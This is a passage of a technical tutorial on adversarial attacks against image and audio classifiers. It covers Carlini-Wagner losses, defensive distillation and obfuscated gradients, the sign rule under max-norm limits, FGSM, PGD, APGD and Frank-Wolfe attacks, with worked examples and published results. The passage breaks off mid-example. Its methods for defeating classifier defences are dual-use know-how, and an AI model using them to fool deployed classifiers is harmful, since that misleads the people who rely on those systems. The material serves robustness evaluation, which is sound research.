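| Margin between logits, smoothed | 100% | 3.43 |

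Carlini and Wagner wrote that the best and worst losses differed by a factor of three in quality, and that cross-entropy, the usual choice at the time, was the worst. But in their results cross-entropy succeeded every time, with 18% to 34% more distortion than the logit margin across all their settings. The losses that often failed were 0.5 − p and the two margins between probabilities. These three succeeded between 17% and 59% of the time against the hardest target for each image.

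They explain that, in the penalty form, the search can leave the original image only if c times the slope of the loss exceeds the slope of the size term. Along a straight line from an image to its adversarial version, they found that the target's logit changes almost linearly. Its probability therefore follows an S-shaped curve, nearly flat at first and steep near the boundary. A value of c large enough to start the search is far too large once the slope increases, so the search then takes overly greedy steps. They report an average gradient of 2⁻²⁰ near the original image and ½ at the nearest adversarial example. With the loss 0.5 − p, the average c was a million.

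For a classifier with two classes, the table gives the slope of each loss with respect to the correct class's logit minus the target class's logit. These slopes show which losses this explanation fits.

| Lead | 0.5 − p | Cross-entropy, targeted | Cross-entropy, untargeted (negated) | Logit margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.0000008 | 1.00 | 0.0000008 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.99 | 0.007 | 1 |
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |

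The explanation fits 0.5 − p and untargeted cross-entropy, whose slopes grow by a factor of several hundred thousand on the way to the boundary. It doesn't fit targeted cross-entropy, the loss that Carlini and Wagner say they tested, because its slope only halves. Their smoothed logit margin also did as well as the plain margin, even though, apart from a constant, it equals targeted cross-entropy computed over only the target and the highest-scoring other class. The slope is therefore unlikely to be why cross-entropy produces extra distortion in targeted attacks. The logit margin avoids the problem in either case, because its slope is always 1.

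### Defensive distillation

Defensive distillation made gradients vanish completely. It uses a softmax that divides every logit by a temperature T before exponentiating. The defender trains one network at a high temperature and records the class probabilities it outputs for each training image. The defender then trains a second network of the same shape, at the same temperature, to reproduce those probabilities, and sets T back to 1 when deploying it.

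During training, the network has to produce confident answers even though the softmax divides its logits by T, so it learns to make the logits about T times larger. At T = 100, Carlini and Wagner measured an average ℓ1 norm of 482 for the distilled network's logits, compared with 5.8 for an ordinary network's. When T is set back to 1, the leading answer's probability is almost exactly 1 and the others are often too small for the computer to store. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* that 32-bit arithmetic rounds exp(−λ) to zero when λ exceeds about 103. With logits of (200, 100, 0), the third answer's probability is exp(−200), so the computer stores it as zero, and a loss computed from that stored value has no usable gradient.

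This is why the defence had looked so strong. In the original tests on handwritten digits, attacks succeeded 91% of the time at T = 1, 24% at T = 5 and 0.5% at T = 100. Carlini and Wagner restored the attack of Szegedy and colleagues by either replacing its loss with the logit margin or dividing the logits by T before the softmax. Their own attacks, which use the logit margin, still succeeded every time, but the average ℓ2 distortion rose from 1.76 to 2.2 on handwritten digits and from 0.33 to 0.60 on small colour photographs.

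Softmax does not fully account for the failed attacks. Dividing the logits by T did not make the fast gradient sign method work, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why. An older attack that changes a few pixels at a time also failed, although it already used the logits. It weighted every logit equally, so a rise in the logit of a class with no real chance of being chosen could outweigh a useful rise in the target's logit.

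### What a failed attack may mean

The distilled network was nearly as vulnerable as an ordinary one, and the attacks failed because of how they computed their gradients. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, looked for similar failures among nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference that year. They use "obfuscated gradients" for cases where the design of a defence deprives the attacker of useful gradients. They found three causes and a remedy for each:

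- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, because the defence contains a step without a derivative or because of numerical errors. The attacker runs the real step forwards but uses a smooth approximation of it to compute the gradient.
- Stochastic gradients come from defences that add randomness. The attacker averages the gradient over many random draws.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients come from defences that run a network repeatedly on its own output, which makes the chain of derivatives very long. The attacker changes variables so that the gradient can bypass the loop.

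By this classification, the rounding in defensive distillation is a numerical error and so belongs with shattered gradients. Seven of the nine defences relied on obfuscated gradients, and the new attacks broke six of those seven completely and the other partially.

Athalye and colleagues also list five warning signs:

- A one-step attack beats an attack with many steps.
- A black-box attack beats a white-box one.
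- An attack with no limit on size still fails on some inputs.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack misses.
- A larger budget doesn't raise the success rate.

Each sign means that the search has missed something it should have found, but the absence of all five doesn't prove that the search succeeded. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the five signs, which researchers had begun to treat as a sufficient test, don't cover every case. Faulty software can also weaken an attack. Cinà and colleagues compared more than 100 implementations and found coding problems that kept many from reaching better solutions or from running at all.

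Changing the loss is an easy way to check a defence's measured robustness. Croce and Hein tested one defence that had 89.48% accuracy under a cross-entropy attack and 0.00% under an attack using the targeted ratio. For another, nearly every coordinate of the gradient was zero and the attack did little. When they divided the logits by constants of up to 1,000, the same attack gave a much more accurate estimate of robustness. *Neural Uncertainty Principle* (2026) describes a more recent defence that strongly resisted standard gradient attacks but had near-zero accuracy when the attack used the ratio.

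### Which losses do current evaluations use?

No single loss is best on every model. Croce and Hein ran the same attack with three losses on 43 models trained to resist max-norm perturbations. The average robust accuracy, which is lower when the attack is stronger, was 54.00% with cross-entropy, 49.46% with the margin and 48.53% with the ratio. On individual models, the margin did up to 21 points worse than the ratio and never more than 5 points better. With ℓ2 perturbations, the choice of loss made little difference.

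Yu and colleagues kept cross-entropy but rescaled the logits. An earlier version of their method divides the logits by the gap between the top two, so (200, 100, 0) becomes (2, 1, 0) again, which restores the gradient. Their new version recalculates the scale at every step to limit rounding errors. The table gives robust accuracy, in per cent, for four defended models that classify small colour photographs, with a max-norm budget of about 8/255. The last column shows accuracy under AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that Croce and Hein assembled.

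| Defence | Cross-entropy | Margin | Ratio | Rescaled cross-entropy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural level sets | 79.12 | 40.07 | 45.10 | 40.12 | 39.77 |
| Adversarial weight perturbation | 63.18 | 60.51 | 60.60 | 60.09 | 60.04 |
| YOPO | 46.05 | 47.02 | 47.55 | 45.08 | 44.83 |
| MMA training | 47.69 | 48.66 | 48.69 | 47.05 | 39.76 |

On the first model, plain cross-entropy overstates robustness by almost 40 points, but on the last two it is a better choice than the margin or the ratio. With MMA training, each loss overstates robustness by more than 7 points, perhaps partly because of the choice of target. When Croce and Hein attacked an MMA-trained model, the untargeted ratio left 50.26% accuracy, while trying nine targets in turn left 41.74%.

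Most current evaluations therefore combine losses. AutoAttack runs one gradient attack with untargeted cross-entropy and another with the targeted ratio. It also runs an attack that looks for the smallest perturbation and one that uses random search without gradients. An input counts as broken if any of the four succeeds. AutoAttack found lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported for all but one of 49 models, and the drop exceeded 10 points for 13 of them. RobustBench, a public ranking of defended models, uses AutoAttack (Valentim, Antunes and Lourenço, 2026, *NERO-Net*). Cross-entropy is still used partly because it beat the ratio in all nine tests that Croce and Hein ran on randomised defences.

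Researchers are still looking for a better single loss, but Liu and colleagues change the loss during the attack. Their method first lowers the correct answer's probability, then uses a new ratio of probabilities to push down the weaker wrong answers one at a time, which leaves more probability for the strongest wrong answer. Its success rate was on average 0.25 percentage points below AutoAttack's, with 15% to 20% of the computation. On one large image classifier, it took about 3 hours and succeeded on 70.31% of images, compared with 112 hours and 70.52% for AutoAttack. Liu and colleagues chose the number and length of the stages by trial and error, and warn that other models or datasets may need different settings.

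## Why does a max-norm limit turn the gradient into its sign?

The gradient of the attacker's loss gives the slope of the loss with respect to every pixel or audio sample. Plain gradient descent changes each coordinate in proportion to its slope. Under a max-norm limit, the attacker does better to use only the sign of each slope and change every coordinate by the same amount.

### The derivation

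Write ℓ(x) for the loss at the input x and g for its gradient there. For a small perturbation, the loss is approximately linear:

ℓ(x + δ) ≈ ℓ(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

The attacker wants the sum of the terms gᵢδᵢ, written g·δ, to be as low as possible while ‖δ‖∞ is at most ε. This limit means that each δᵢ must lie between −ε and ε. A large change to one coordinate doesn't use up any of the allowance for the others, so the attacker can minimise each term separately. If gᵢ is positive, the term is lowest at δᵢ = −ε. If gᵢ is negative, it is lowest at δᵢ = +ε. Either way the term equals −ε|gᵢ|. The best perturbation is therefore

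δᵢ = −ε · sign(gᵢ)

and the loss falls by ε(|g₁| + … + |gₙ|), which is ε‖g‖₁. A coordinate with a slope of exactly zero has no effect in this approximation, and the formula leaves it unchanged.

In the two-weight model from the first section, the gradient was (−1, 0.5), and subtracting a tenth of it lowered the loss from 0.693 to 0.576. That perturbation, (0.1, −0.05), has a max-norm of 0.1, but it changes the second coordinate by only half of what a max-norm limit of 0.1 allows. The sign rule gives (0.1, −0.1), which lowers the loss to 0.554.

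The sign rule's gain over the scaled gradient is larger when the slopes are uneven. Suppose an input has 100 coordinates, one with a slope of 10 and the rest with a slope of 1. If the attacker scales the gradient until its largest change is ε, the other 99 coordinates change by only ε/10 each, and the loss falls by 19.9ε. With the sign rule, it falls by 109ε.

### What other limits would give

Under an ℓ2 limit, the squared changes to the coordinates must add up to no more than ε², so a larger change to one coordinate leaves less room to change the others. The best perturbation is −εg/‖g‖₂, which points directly against the gradient and lowers the loss by ε‖g‖₂. Under an ℓ1 limit, the absolute changes must add up to no more than ε. Each unit of change to coordinate i lowers the loss by |gᵢ|, so the attacker should put the entire change of ε into the coordinate with the steepest slope.

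These results are cases of one rule. The greatest fall in the linearised loss is ε times the dual norm of g, which is the largest value of g·v when v has a norm of at most 1. The ℓp and ℓq norms are dual when 1/p + 1/q = 1, so the max-norm and the ℓ1 norm are each other's duals, and the ℓ2 norm is its own.

Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, prove that under an ℓp limit the size of the best change to coordinate i is proportional to |gᵢ| raised to the power q − 1. For the max-norm, q is 1 and the power is zero, so every coordinate with a nonzero slope changes by the same amount, up to sign. For the ℓ2 norm, the power is 1, so the change is proportional to the slope. As p approaches 1, the power grows without limit and the change concentrates on the steepest coordinate. If several coordinates tie for steepest,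 the attacker can split an ℓ1 budget among them in any proportion.

The small classifier from the second section, whose margin is 2 + 3δ₁ + δ₂, has the gradient (3, 1). To bring the margin to zero, ε times the dual norm of the gradient has to equal 2. The last three columns give the size of each solution in all three norms.

| Limit | Dual norm of (3, 1) | Smallest successful perturbation | Its max-norm | Its ℓ2 norm | Its ℓ1 norm |
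|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max-norm | 4 | (−0.5, −0.5) | 0.5 | 0.71 | 1 |
| ℓ2 | 3.16 | (−0.6, −0.2) | 0.6 | 0.63 | 0.8 |
| ℓ1 | 3 | (−0.667, 0) | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 |

Each perturbation is the smallest in its own norm and in neither of the others.

For a two-class linear classifier with score f(x) and weights w, the ℓ2 solution is −f(x)w/‖w‖₂². A score of 2 and weights of (3, 1) again give (−0.6, −0.2). *Adversarial Examples* (2017), a survey of attacks and defences, notes that the approach extends to other norms. In *DeepFool* (2015), Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard used it for the kind of attack mentioned in the second section, which repeatedly moves to the nearest boundary of a linear approximation.

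The choice of norm also affects how visible the changes are. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2022) write in *Multiple Perturbation Attack* that ℓ1 attacks usually leave scattered abnormal pixels that are easy to notice, at least in small images. These attacks change several pixels because each pixel can only go as far as black or white, and the rest of the budget then goes to the pixels with the next steepest slopes. Tran and colleagues add that the max-norm has become the default limit in research on attacks.

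The same choice of norm arises in training networks. *The Geometry of Sign Gradient Descent* (Balles, Pedregosa and Le Roux, 2020) lists three training methods that each follow steepest descent under a different norm: gradient descent under the ℓ2 norm, sign descent under the max-norm, and coordinate descent, which adjusts one weight at a time, under the ℓ1 norm. Adam, one of the most widely used training methods, is close to sign descent. *Old Optimizer, New Norm* (Bernstein and Newhouse, 2024) shows that Adam becomes exactly sign descent when its running averages are switched off.

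### The fast gradient sign method

The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues, or FGSM, applies the sign rule once. The attacker computes the gradient at the original input and takes a single step that uses the whole budget. In the original, untargeted version, the step is

δ = ε · sign(gradient of the correct answer's loss)

FGSM needs only one backward pass through the network, whereas the penalty method of Szegedy and colleagues runs an optimisation for each image. The scale of the gradient also has no effect on the perturbation, because making every slope a million times smaller leaves the signs the same. The step fails only where the computer has rounded a slope to zero or calculated the wrong sign.

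Goodfellow and colleagues reported these results in 2014. MNIST contains images of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs. A maxout network is a neural network whose units each output the largest of several linear functions.

| Model | Images | ε | Error rate | Average confidence in the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax classifier without hidden layers | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
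| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

They also changed the answer that GoogLeNet, a large image classifier, gave for a photograph, using an ε of only 0.007.

These budgets are on different scales. The MNIST pixels run from 0 to 1, so 0.25 is a quarter of the full range and easy to see. The CIFAR-10 images were rescaled to a standard deviation of about 0.5. For GoogLeNet, 0.007 was about one step of an 8-bit image on the network's input scale. All these networks were undefended, and any wrong answer counted as a success for the attack.

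### Many small changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues also used the sign rule to explain why adversarial examples exist. They argued that deep networks are too linear, partly because designers choose components that behave almost linearly and are therefore easy to train. Others had suspected that the networks were too nonlinear.

If a linear model computes w·x from n coordinates and its weights have average absolute value m, the perturbation ε·sign(w) raises the output by ε‖w‖₁ = εmn. The perturbation's max-norm stays ε however large n is, so with enough inputs, tiny changes to each one can add up to a large change in the output.

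One second of audio has 16,000 samples. Suppose they are scaled to lie between −1 and 1, every weight has a size of 0.001, and ε is 0.01. Each sample then moves the output by 0.00001. If every change has the right sign, the total is

16,000 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.16

If each sample instead changes by +0.01 or −0.01 at random, the contributions are as large as before, but most of them cancel. The typical size of a sum of n independent random contributions grows with √n, which is about 126 here, so the output typically moves by 126 × 0.00001, or about 0.0013. The aligned perturbation moves it 126 times as far, although both perturbations have the same max-norm and ℓ2 norm and differ only in their signs. To move the output by 0.16, random noise would have to change each sample by about 1.26, which is more than the largest amplitude the recording can hold.

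The slopes of a real network are not all the same size, which reduces the advantage. To first order, aligned noise changes the loss by ε‖g‖₁, and random ±ε noise typically changes it by ε‖g‖₂. The ratio ‖g‖₁/‖g‖₂ is √n if all the slopes are equally steep and 1 if only one is nonzero. *Improved Robustness to Adversarial Examples Using Lipschitz Regularization of the Loss* (Finlay, Oberman and Abbasi, 2018) reports both norms for CIFAR-10 images. These have 3,072 coordinates, so the ratio can be at most about 55. For an undefended nine-layer network, the largest ℓ1 norm on any test image was 490 and the largest ℓ2 norm was 13.9, a ratio of 35. For a 34-layer network, the maxima were 2,702 and 73.7, a ratio of 37. These ratios are rough because the two maxima may come from different images, but they suggest that the gradient is spread over a large share of the pixels.

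Goodfellow and colleagues found that training on random noise gives a network little protection against noise aligned with the gradient's sign. A maxout network trained on digits with random noise of ±ε added to each pixel misclassified 86.2% of FGSM images, compared with 89.4% after ordinary training. Training on FGSM images instead lowered the error rate to 17.9%.

The effect εmn grows in proportion to n only if the weights stay the same size as the input grows. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) point out in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* that they usually don't. Developers start training with smaller weights in units that have more inputs, typically in proportion to 1/√n, so that signals stay about the same size from layer to layer. The aligned effect then grows with √n. In the audio example, a four-second clip has 64,000 samples,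 and the weights would be 0.0005 instead of 0.001. Aligned noise then moves the output by 0.32, twice as far as before rather than four times. Random noise still moves it by about 0.0013.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that the √n rule holds for many common networks before they are trained, then tested whether it still holds afterward. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to as many as 256 pixels per side by copying pixels, which adds coordinates but no information, and trained a network for each size. The average ℓ1 norm of the gradient still rose linearly with √n, and the networks trained on larger images were easier to attack but just as accurate on unaltered images. Training on adversarial examples weakened this effect, and strong enough adversarial training removed it.

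### Why limit the largest change?

Goodfellow and colleagues chose the max-norm because they argued that a classifier should not react to differences too small for the image file to store (see the first section). This argument applies the same limit to each pixel separately, however many pixels there are, and so does a max-norm budget.

An ℓ2 or ℓ1 budget would have to grow with the input to allow the same change per coordinate. If every sample in a one-second audio clip at 16 kHz changes by 0.01, the ℓ2 norm of the change is 1.26 and the ℓ1 norm is 160. For a four-second clip, they are 2.53 and 640, but the max-norm is 0.01 for both clips. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues therefore multiply the max-norm budget by n^(1/p), where n is the number of coordinates, to get a comparable ℓp budget.

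The precision argument supports using a max-norm limit better than it supports the budgets that researchers use. A budget of 0.25 on handwritten digits is about 64 steps of an 8-bit image. Goodfellow and colleagues justified it on the grounds that each pixel means roughly "ink" or "no ink" and that people can still read the altered digits. In the audio example, 0.01 is about 328 steps of a 16-bit recording. Showing that such a change is harmless requires evidence about hearing, because the precision of the file isn't enough to establish it.

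### When is the linear argument exact?

The sign rule gives the best possible perturbation, for any ε, in logistic regression, a linear model with two possible answers that turns w·x into a probability. The model with two weights is an example. Its loss is curved, so for ε = 0.1 the linear estimate of the fall is 0.15, while the true fall is 0.139. But the loss always falls as w·x rises, and the sign rule raises w·x as far as the limit allows. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression model to tell the digit 3 from the digit 7. Sign-rule perturbations with ε = 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

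With more than two possible answers, the rule can fail even for a linear classifier. The best perturbation usually differs from one wrong answer to another, and the highest-scoring wrong answer may change as the perturbation grows.

The logits of a ReLU network consist of linear pieces, and Roth and colleagues note that the input stays on one piece as long as no unit switches on or off. Once a unit switches, the slopes change, and a single step can overshoot. Suppose that the loss is

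2 + 3δ₁ + |δ₂ + 0.1| − 0.1

which a few ReLU units can compute. At the origin, the loss is 2 and the gradient is (3, 1), as for the margin of the small classifier. Up to ε = 0.1 the linear estimate is exact. For ε = 0.5 it predicts that the perturbation (−0.5, −0.5) will bring the loss down to 0, but the true value is 0.8. Leaving the second coordinate alone would give 0.5, and changing it by −0.1 would give 0.4. The sign rule does badly here because it moves the second coordinate by the full budget, although its slope is shallow and soon reverses.

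For smooth losses, Finlay and colleagues show that the error of the linear estimate is of order ε². Halving ε halves the predicted fall in the loss but cuts the error to about a quarter, so the estimate is good for a small enough ε. How small ε must be depends on the number of coordinates, n. A sign step changes all of them, so its ℓ2 length is ε√n, or 1.26 for the one-second clip. The results of Balles and colleagues imply that the bound on the error can be up to n times as large as for a step of ℓ2 length ε. The worst case requires the loss to curve strongly in the direction of the step.

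Goodfellow and colleagues examined how linear trained networks are in practice by plotting a maxout network's logits for one digit as they increased ε along the FGSM direction. The logits followed straight segments, and the wrong answers persisted over a wide range of ε. They also tested a radial basis function network, a nonlinear model that is confident only near particular points. It misclassified 55.4% of the FGSM digits, but its average confidence in those wrong answers was only 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on unaltered digits. This fits the linear explanation, though such networks generalise poorly, and attempts to train deep versions that resisted attack produced high training error.

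Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested the linear estimate more directly. They trained CIFAR-10 networks with several methods and attacked them with a budget of 0.5% of the pixel range, which is too small to see. The average size of the gradient predicted almost exactly how often the attacks succeeded, regardless of the training method. The attacks took many steps, so they could have exploited curvature if it had mattered much. This is good evidence that the size of the gradient explains most of the vulnerability at that budget, but weaker evidence for the budget of 8/255 used in many evaluations, which is about six times as large.

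At larger budgets, one step is often not enough. In the lecture notes *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018) discourage using FGSM for attack or defence, because it works only if the gradient at one point predicts the loss throughout the allowed region. FGSM also fails at targeted attacks on speech recognisers, where the attack must make the recogniser output an entire chosen transcript. Finlay and colleagues compared seven attacks on networks that classify small photographs. Under the max-norm, FGSM repeated in small steps, with a new gradient at each step, was the most effective attack on every network.

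## How do repeated steps find small perturbations within the limit?

One FGSM step is often not enough, so most attacks take many small steps and compute a new gradient before each one. Fixed-budget and minimum-norm attacks both do this, but minimum-norm attacks must also search for the smallest limit at which they still succeed.

### The iterative sign method

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, repeated FGSM with a small step size s. They called this the basic iterative method. Written for a loss that the attacker minimises, it runs as follows:

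1. Start with δ = 0.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at x + δ.
3. Set δ ← clip(δ − s · sign(gradient)), where clip moves any coordinate outside the range from −ε to ε to the nearer end.
4. Clip x + δ to the range that the file format allows.
5. Go back to line 2 until the chosen number of steps is complete.

FGSM overshoots on the loss from the end of the last section, 2 + 3δ₁ + |δ₂ + 0.1| − 0.1. With ε = 0.5, FGSM lowers the loss from 2 to 0.8, while the best allowed perturbation, (−0.5, −0.1), lowers it to 0.4. The table shows three steps of the iterative method with a step size of 0.2, leaving out the file's range.

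| Step | Signs of the gradient | δ before clipping | δ after clipping | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | (0, 0) | 2 |
| 1 | (+, −) after the step, (+, +) before it | (−0.2, −0.2) | (−0.2, −0.2) | 1.4 |
| 2 | (+, −) | (−0.4, 0) | (−0.4, 0) | 0.8 |
| 3 | (+, +) | (−0.6, −0.2) | (−0.5, −0.2) | 0.5 |

The second step corrects the overshoot in the second coordinate, which FGSM can't do. More steps of the same size don't help, because the second coordinate keeps jumping between −0.2 and 0, on either side of its best value, and the loss stays at 0.5. A step of 0.1 would move the coordinate to −0.1 and lower the loss to 0.4.

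Smaller steps are more precise but require more gradient computations, and there must be enough of them to reach the limit ε. Kurakin and colleagues changed each pixel by 1 per step on the scale from 0 to 255. They set the number of steps to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, which gives 5 steps for ε = 4 and 20 for ε = 16. They chose this rule by judgement, to reach the limit with a manageable amount of computation.

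They also ran a targeted version, which aimed at the class that the network considered least likely for each image. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, many of them similar, so an untargeted attack may only change the network's prediction from one breed of sled dog to another.

All three attacks were tested on the Inception v3 network with the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. FGSM cut the network's accuracy by half at the smallest budget, ε = 2, but raising ε to 32 barely changed the result. Accuracy fell to almost zero only at ε = 128, where the noise also made the images unrecognisable to people. The basic iterative method reduced accuracy more than FGSM for budgets below 48 and stopped improving above that. The least-likely-class version made the network misclassify most images at fairly small budgets, but the accuracy results do not show how often the network gave the target class.

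### Random starts and restarts

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) used the same update and called it projected gradient descent, or PGD. The name covers any method that takes a gradient step and then moves back to the nearest allowed point. For a max-norm limit, they stepped along the gradient's sign, partly because this makes the step size easier to choose.

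They replaced δ = 0 in line 1 with a random start, with each coordinate drawn uniformly between −ε and ε. Because a single descent can get stuck in a local minimum, an attacker with enough compute runs the whole search several times from new random starts, called restarts. The attack counts as successful if any run succeeds.

Mądry and colleagues attacked two networks they had trained on PGD examples to make them robust. The table shows the networks' accuracy under attack. On a scale from 0 to 1, each pixel value could change by at most 0.3 for handwritten digits and 8/255 for the small photographs of CIFAR-10.

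| Images | Attack | Steps | Starts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | None | | | 98.8% |
| Digits | FGSM | 1 | 1 | 95.6% |
| Digits | PGD | 40 | 1 | 93.2% |
| Digits | PGD | 100 | 1 | 91.8% |
| Digits | PGD | 40 | 20 | 90.4% |
| Digits | PGD | 100 | 20 | 89.3% |
| Photographs | None | | | 87.3% |
| Photographs | FGSM | 1 | 1 | 56.1% |
| Photographs | PGD | 7 | 1 | 50.0% |
| Photographs | PGD | 20 | 1 | 45.8% |

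An evaluation with FGSM alone would have overstated the robustness of the second network by at least 10 points. On the digits, longer runs and more starts both strengthened the attack. The 40-step runs used a step size of 0.01, so a pixel could move by at most 0.4. The allowed range is 0.6 wide, so a pixel that started at the wrong end could not reach the other.

To test how much the starting point matters, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts for each of several test images. The runs ended at very different perturbations, about as far apart as random points within the limit. Some pointed partly against FGSM's direction. But the final losses for each image were close together, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack that relies only on gradients of the loss would find perturbations with much higher loss than PGD does, and that a network robust to PGD would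 therefore resist all such attacks.

The conjecture was a reasonable guide for training. Three years later, Croce and Hein still counted training on PGD examples among the few defences that nobody had broken. The conjecture is less reliable for measuring robustness. Running the attack from twenty starting points instead of one lowered accuracy on the digits by about 3 percentage points, so even small differences in loss can decide whether an attack succeeds. Changing the loss function can have a much larger effect, as described in the third section.

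*Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports PGD attacks with three random starts per image on vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, and on CLIP models, which match images with text. The restarts raised the attacks' success rates on all four datasets but did not change which type of model was more vulnerable.

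### APGD: choosing the step size automatically

Croce and Hein found that PGD with a fixed step size soon stops improving, whatever step size the attacker chooses. Very small steps delay this but don't lead to better results. PGD also behaves the same whether it has 25 steps left or 1,000, and it doesn't adjust when progress stops. Their replacement, Auto-PGD (APGD), adjusts the step size automatically, so the attacker chooses only the number of steps.

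APGD begins with a step size of 2ε, the full width of the allowed range. Its first step therefore moves every coordinate with a nonzero slope to +ε or −ε, wherever it started. If the search starts from the original input, this step is the same as FGSM. Later steps add momentum by taking 75% of an ordinary PGD step, adding 25% of the previous move and clipping the result. The momentum keeps the large early steps from changing direction too abruptly.

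At certain checkpoints, APGD decides whether to halve the step size. It does so in either of two cases:

- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint improved the loss.
- The step size stayed the same at the last checkpoint, and the best loss has not improved since.

The second rule catches searches that cycle, where many steps seem to make progress but none beats the best point found so far. Whenever APGD halves the step size, it also returns to that best point, because smaller steps search a smaller area and should start from a good place.

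The first checkpoint comes after 22% of the steps. Each interval is then 3 percentage points shorter than the one before, down to a minimum of 6. In a run of 100 steps, the checkpoints fall after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. This schedule allows the search to explore with large steps early on and to reduce the step size more often towards the end.

In the small example, a step size of 0.2 left the loss stuck at 0.5. At the next checkpoint, APGD would halve the step size to 0.1 and return to the best point so far, because too few steps had improved the loss. If we ignore momentum, the next step would reach the minimum of 0.4.

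Croce and Hein used APGD for the third section's comparison of three losses on 43 models. They also ran six versions of PGD on the same models, using three step sizes, each with and without momentum. The table compares APGD with the PGD version that most often did best, which used momentum and a step size of ε/4.

| Loss | Average accuracy under PGD | Average accuracy under APGD | Models on which APGD beat all six versions |
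|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.84% | 54.00% | 32 of 43 |
| Margin | 50.42% | 49.46% | 37 of 43 |
| Ratio (DLR) | 50.47% | 48.53% | 35 of 43 |

The average gain is only 1 to 2 points, so a well-chosen fixed step size works almost as well. APGD's main advantage is that it doesn't need a step size tuned for each new model. It did worse than PGD mainly on models whose defences obscure the gradient, where PGD worked best with very large steps throughout. In a separate test on the networks of Mądry and colleagues, APGD reached higher cross-entropy than PGD with momentum at every number of steps tried. The differences were modest, but they count against the conjecture that gradient attacks can't do much better than PGD.

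Liu and colleagues compared PGD and APGD again in 2026. On a CIFAR-10 network trained to resist attack, APGD succeeded where PGD failed on 0.73% of the dataset, and the reverse happened on fewer than 0.03%. The next table shows success rates on that network as the max-norm budget grows. SDM is the attack by Liu and colleagues that changes its loss in stages.

| Attack | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 | 20/255 | 24/255 |
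|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 31.53% | 56.55% | 78.79% | 92.12% | 97.78% | 99.43% |
| APGD | 31.81% | 57.28% | 79.79% | 92.93% | 98.27% | 99.60% |
| SDM | 33.21% | 58.79% | 80.16% | 92.63% | 97.92% | 99.46% |

In Liu and colleagues' results, APGD is slightly ahead of SDM from 16/255 upwards, although they write that SDM did best at every budget. The choice of attack changes the success rate by at most about 2 points, far less than raising the budget from 4/255 to 8/255 does.

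They also found that APGD performs poorly with 20 steps or fewer. This is partly because they divided the steps among five starts. With 20 steps in total, each run had only four, which left APGD little time to adjust its step size.

### Frank-Wolfe attacks

PGD may step outside the budget and then has to return. Frank-Wolfe methods, named after the inventors of a classic optimisation algorithm, never leave it. At each step, the attacker finds the point v that would be best within the budget if the loss were linear. Under a max-norm limit, this is the FGSM perturbation for the current gradient, v = −ε · sign(gradient). The attacker then moves part of the way towards it:

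δ ← (1 − γ)δ + γv

The fraction γ lies between 0 and 1, so the result is a weighted average of two allowed perturbations and also lies within the budget. *Empirical Evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe Methods for Constructing White-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Korotkova and Katrutsa, 2025) gives γ = 2/(k + 2) as a standard choice, where k counts the steps from zero, so the fractions are 1, 2/3, 1/2 and so on.

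On the small example, the first step matches FGSM and gives (−0.5, −0.5), with a loss of 0.8. The second coordinate has gone too far, so the sign of its gradient reverses and the next step moves it to 0.17, where the loss is 0.67. The third step moves it to −0.17, where the loss is 0.47. The shrinking fraction reduces the jumps that kept the iterative sign method at 0.5.

Avoiding projection saves little time under a max-norm limit, because clipping takes very little computation. It matters more for the ℓ1 norm, where no simple formula gives the nearest allowed point. Korotkova and Katrutsa compared Frank-Wolfe methods with PGD only under ℓ1 limits, so their results don't show whether Frank-Wolfe attacks would do better than PGD under a max-norm limit. On one CIFAR-10 network with 94.37% accuracy, ten Frank-Wolfe steps with the largest budget reduced accuracy to 92.08%, compared with 94.19%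 for PGD. The perturbations changed fewer than three values per image on average.

### Why penalising the max-norm fails

An attacker who wants the smallest successful max-norm can run a fixed-budget attack with many values of ε and keep the smallest that works. The penalty form from the second section seems more direct, with the max-norm as the measure of size:

minimise ‖δ‖∞ + c · ℓ(f(x + δ), y)

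Carlini and Wagner tried penalizing the max-norm directly and got very poor results, because the penalty depends only on the largest coordinate. If one coordinate is 0.5 and another is just below it, the penalty's gradient reduces the first and does nothing to the second. The task loss may then push the second above the first. On the next step, the penalty reduces only the second, and the first can grow again. Both coordinates keep oscillating around 0.5, and the search makes almost no progress.

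The small classifier with margin 2 + 3δ₁ + δ₂ shows the same problem. Its smallest successful perturbation in the max-norm is (−0.5, −0.5). In this example, the loss is the margin cut off at zero, c is 0.3, and each step subtracts 0.1 times the gradient. The search starts very close to the solution.

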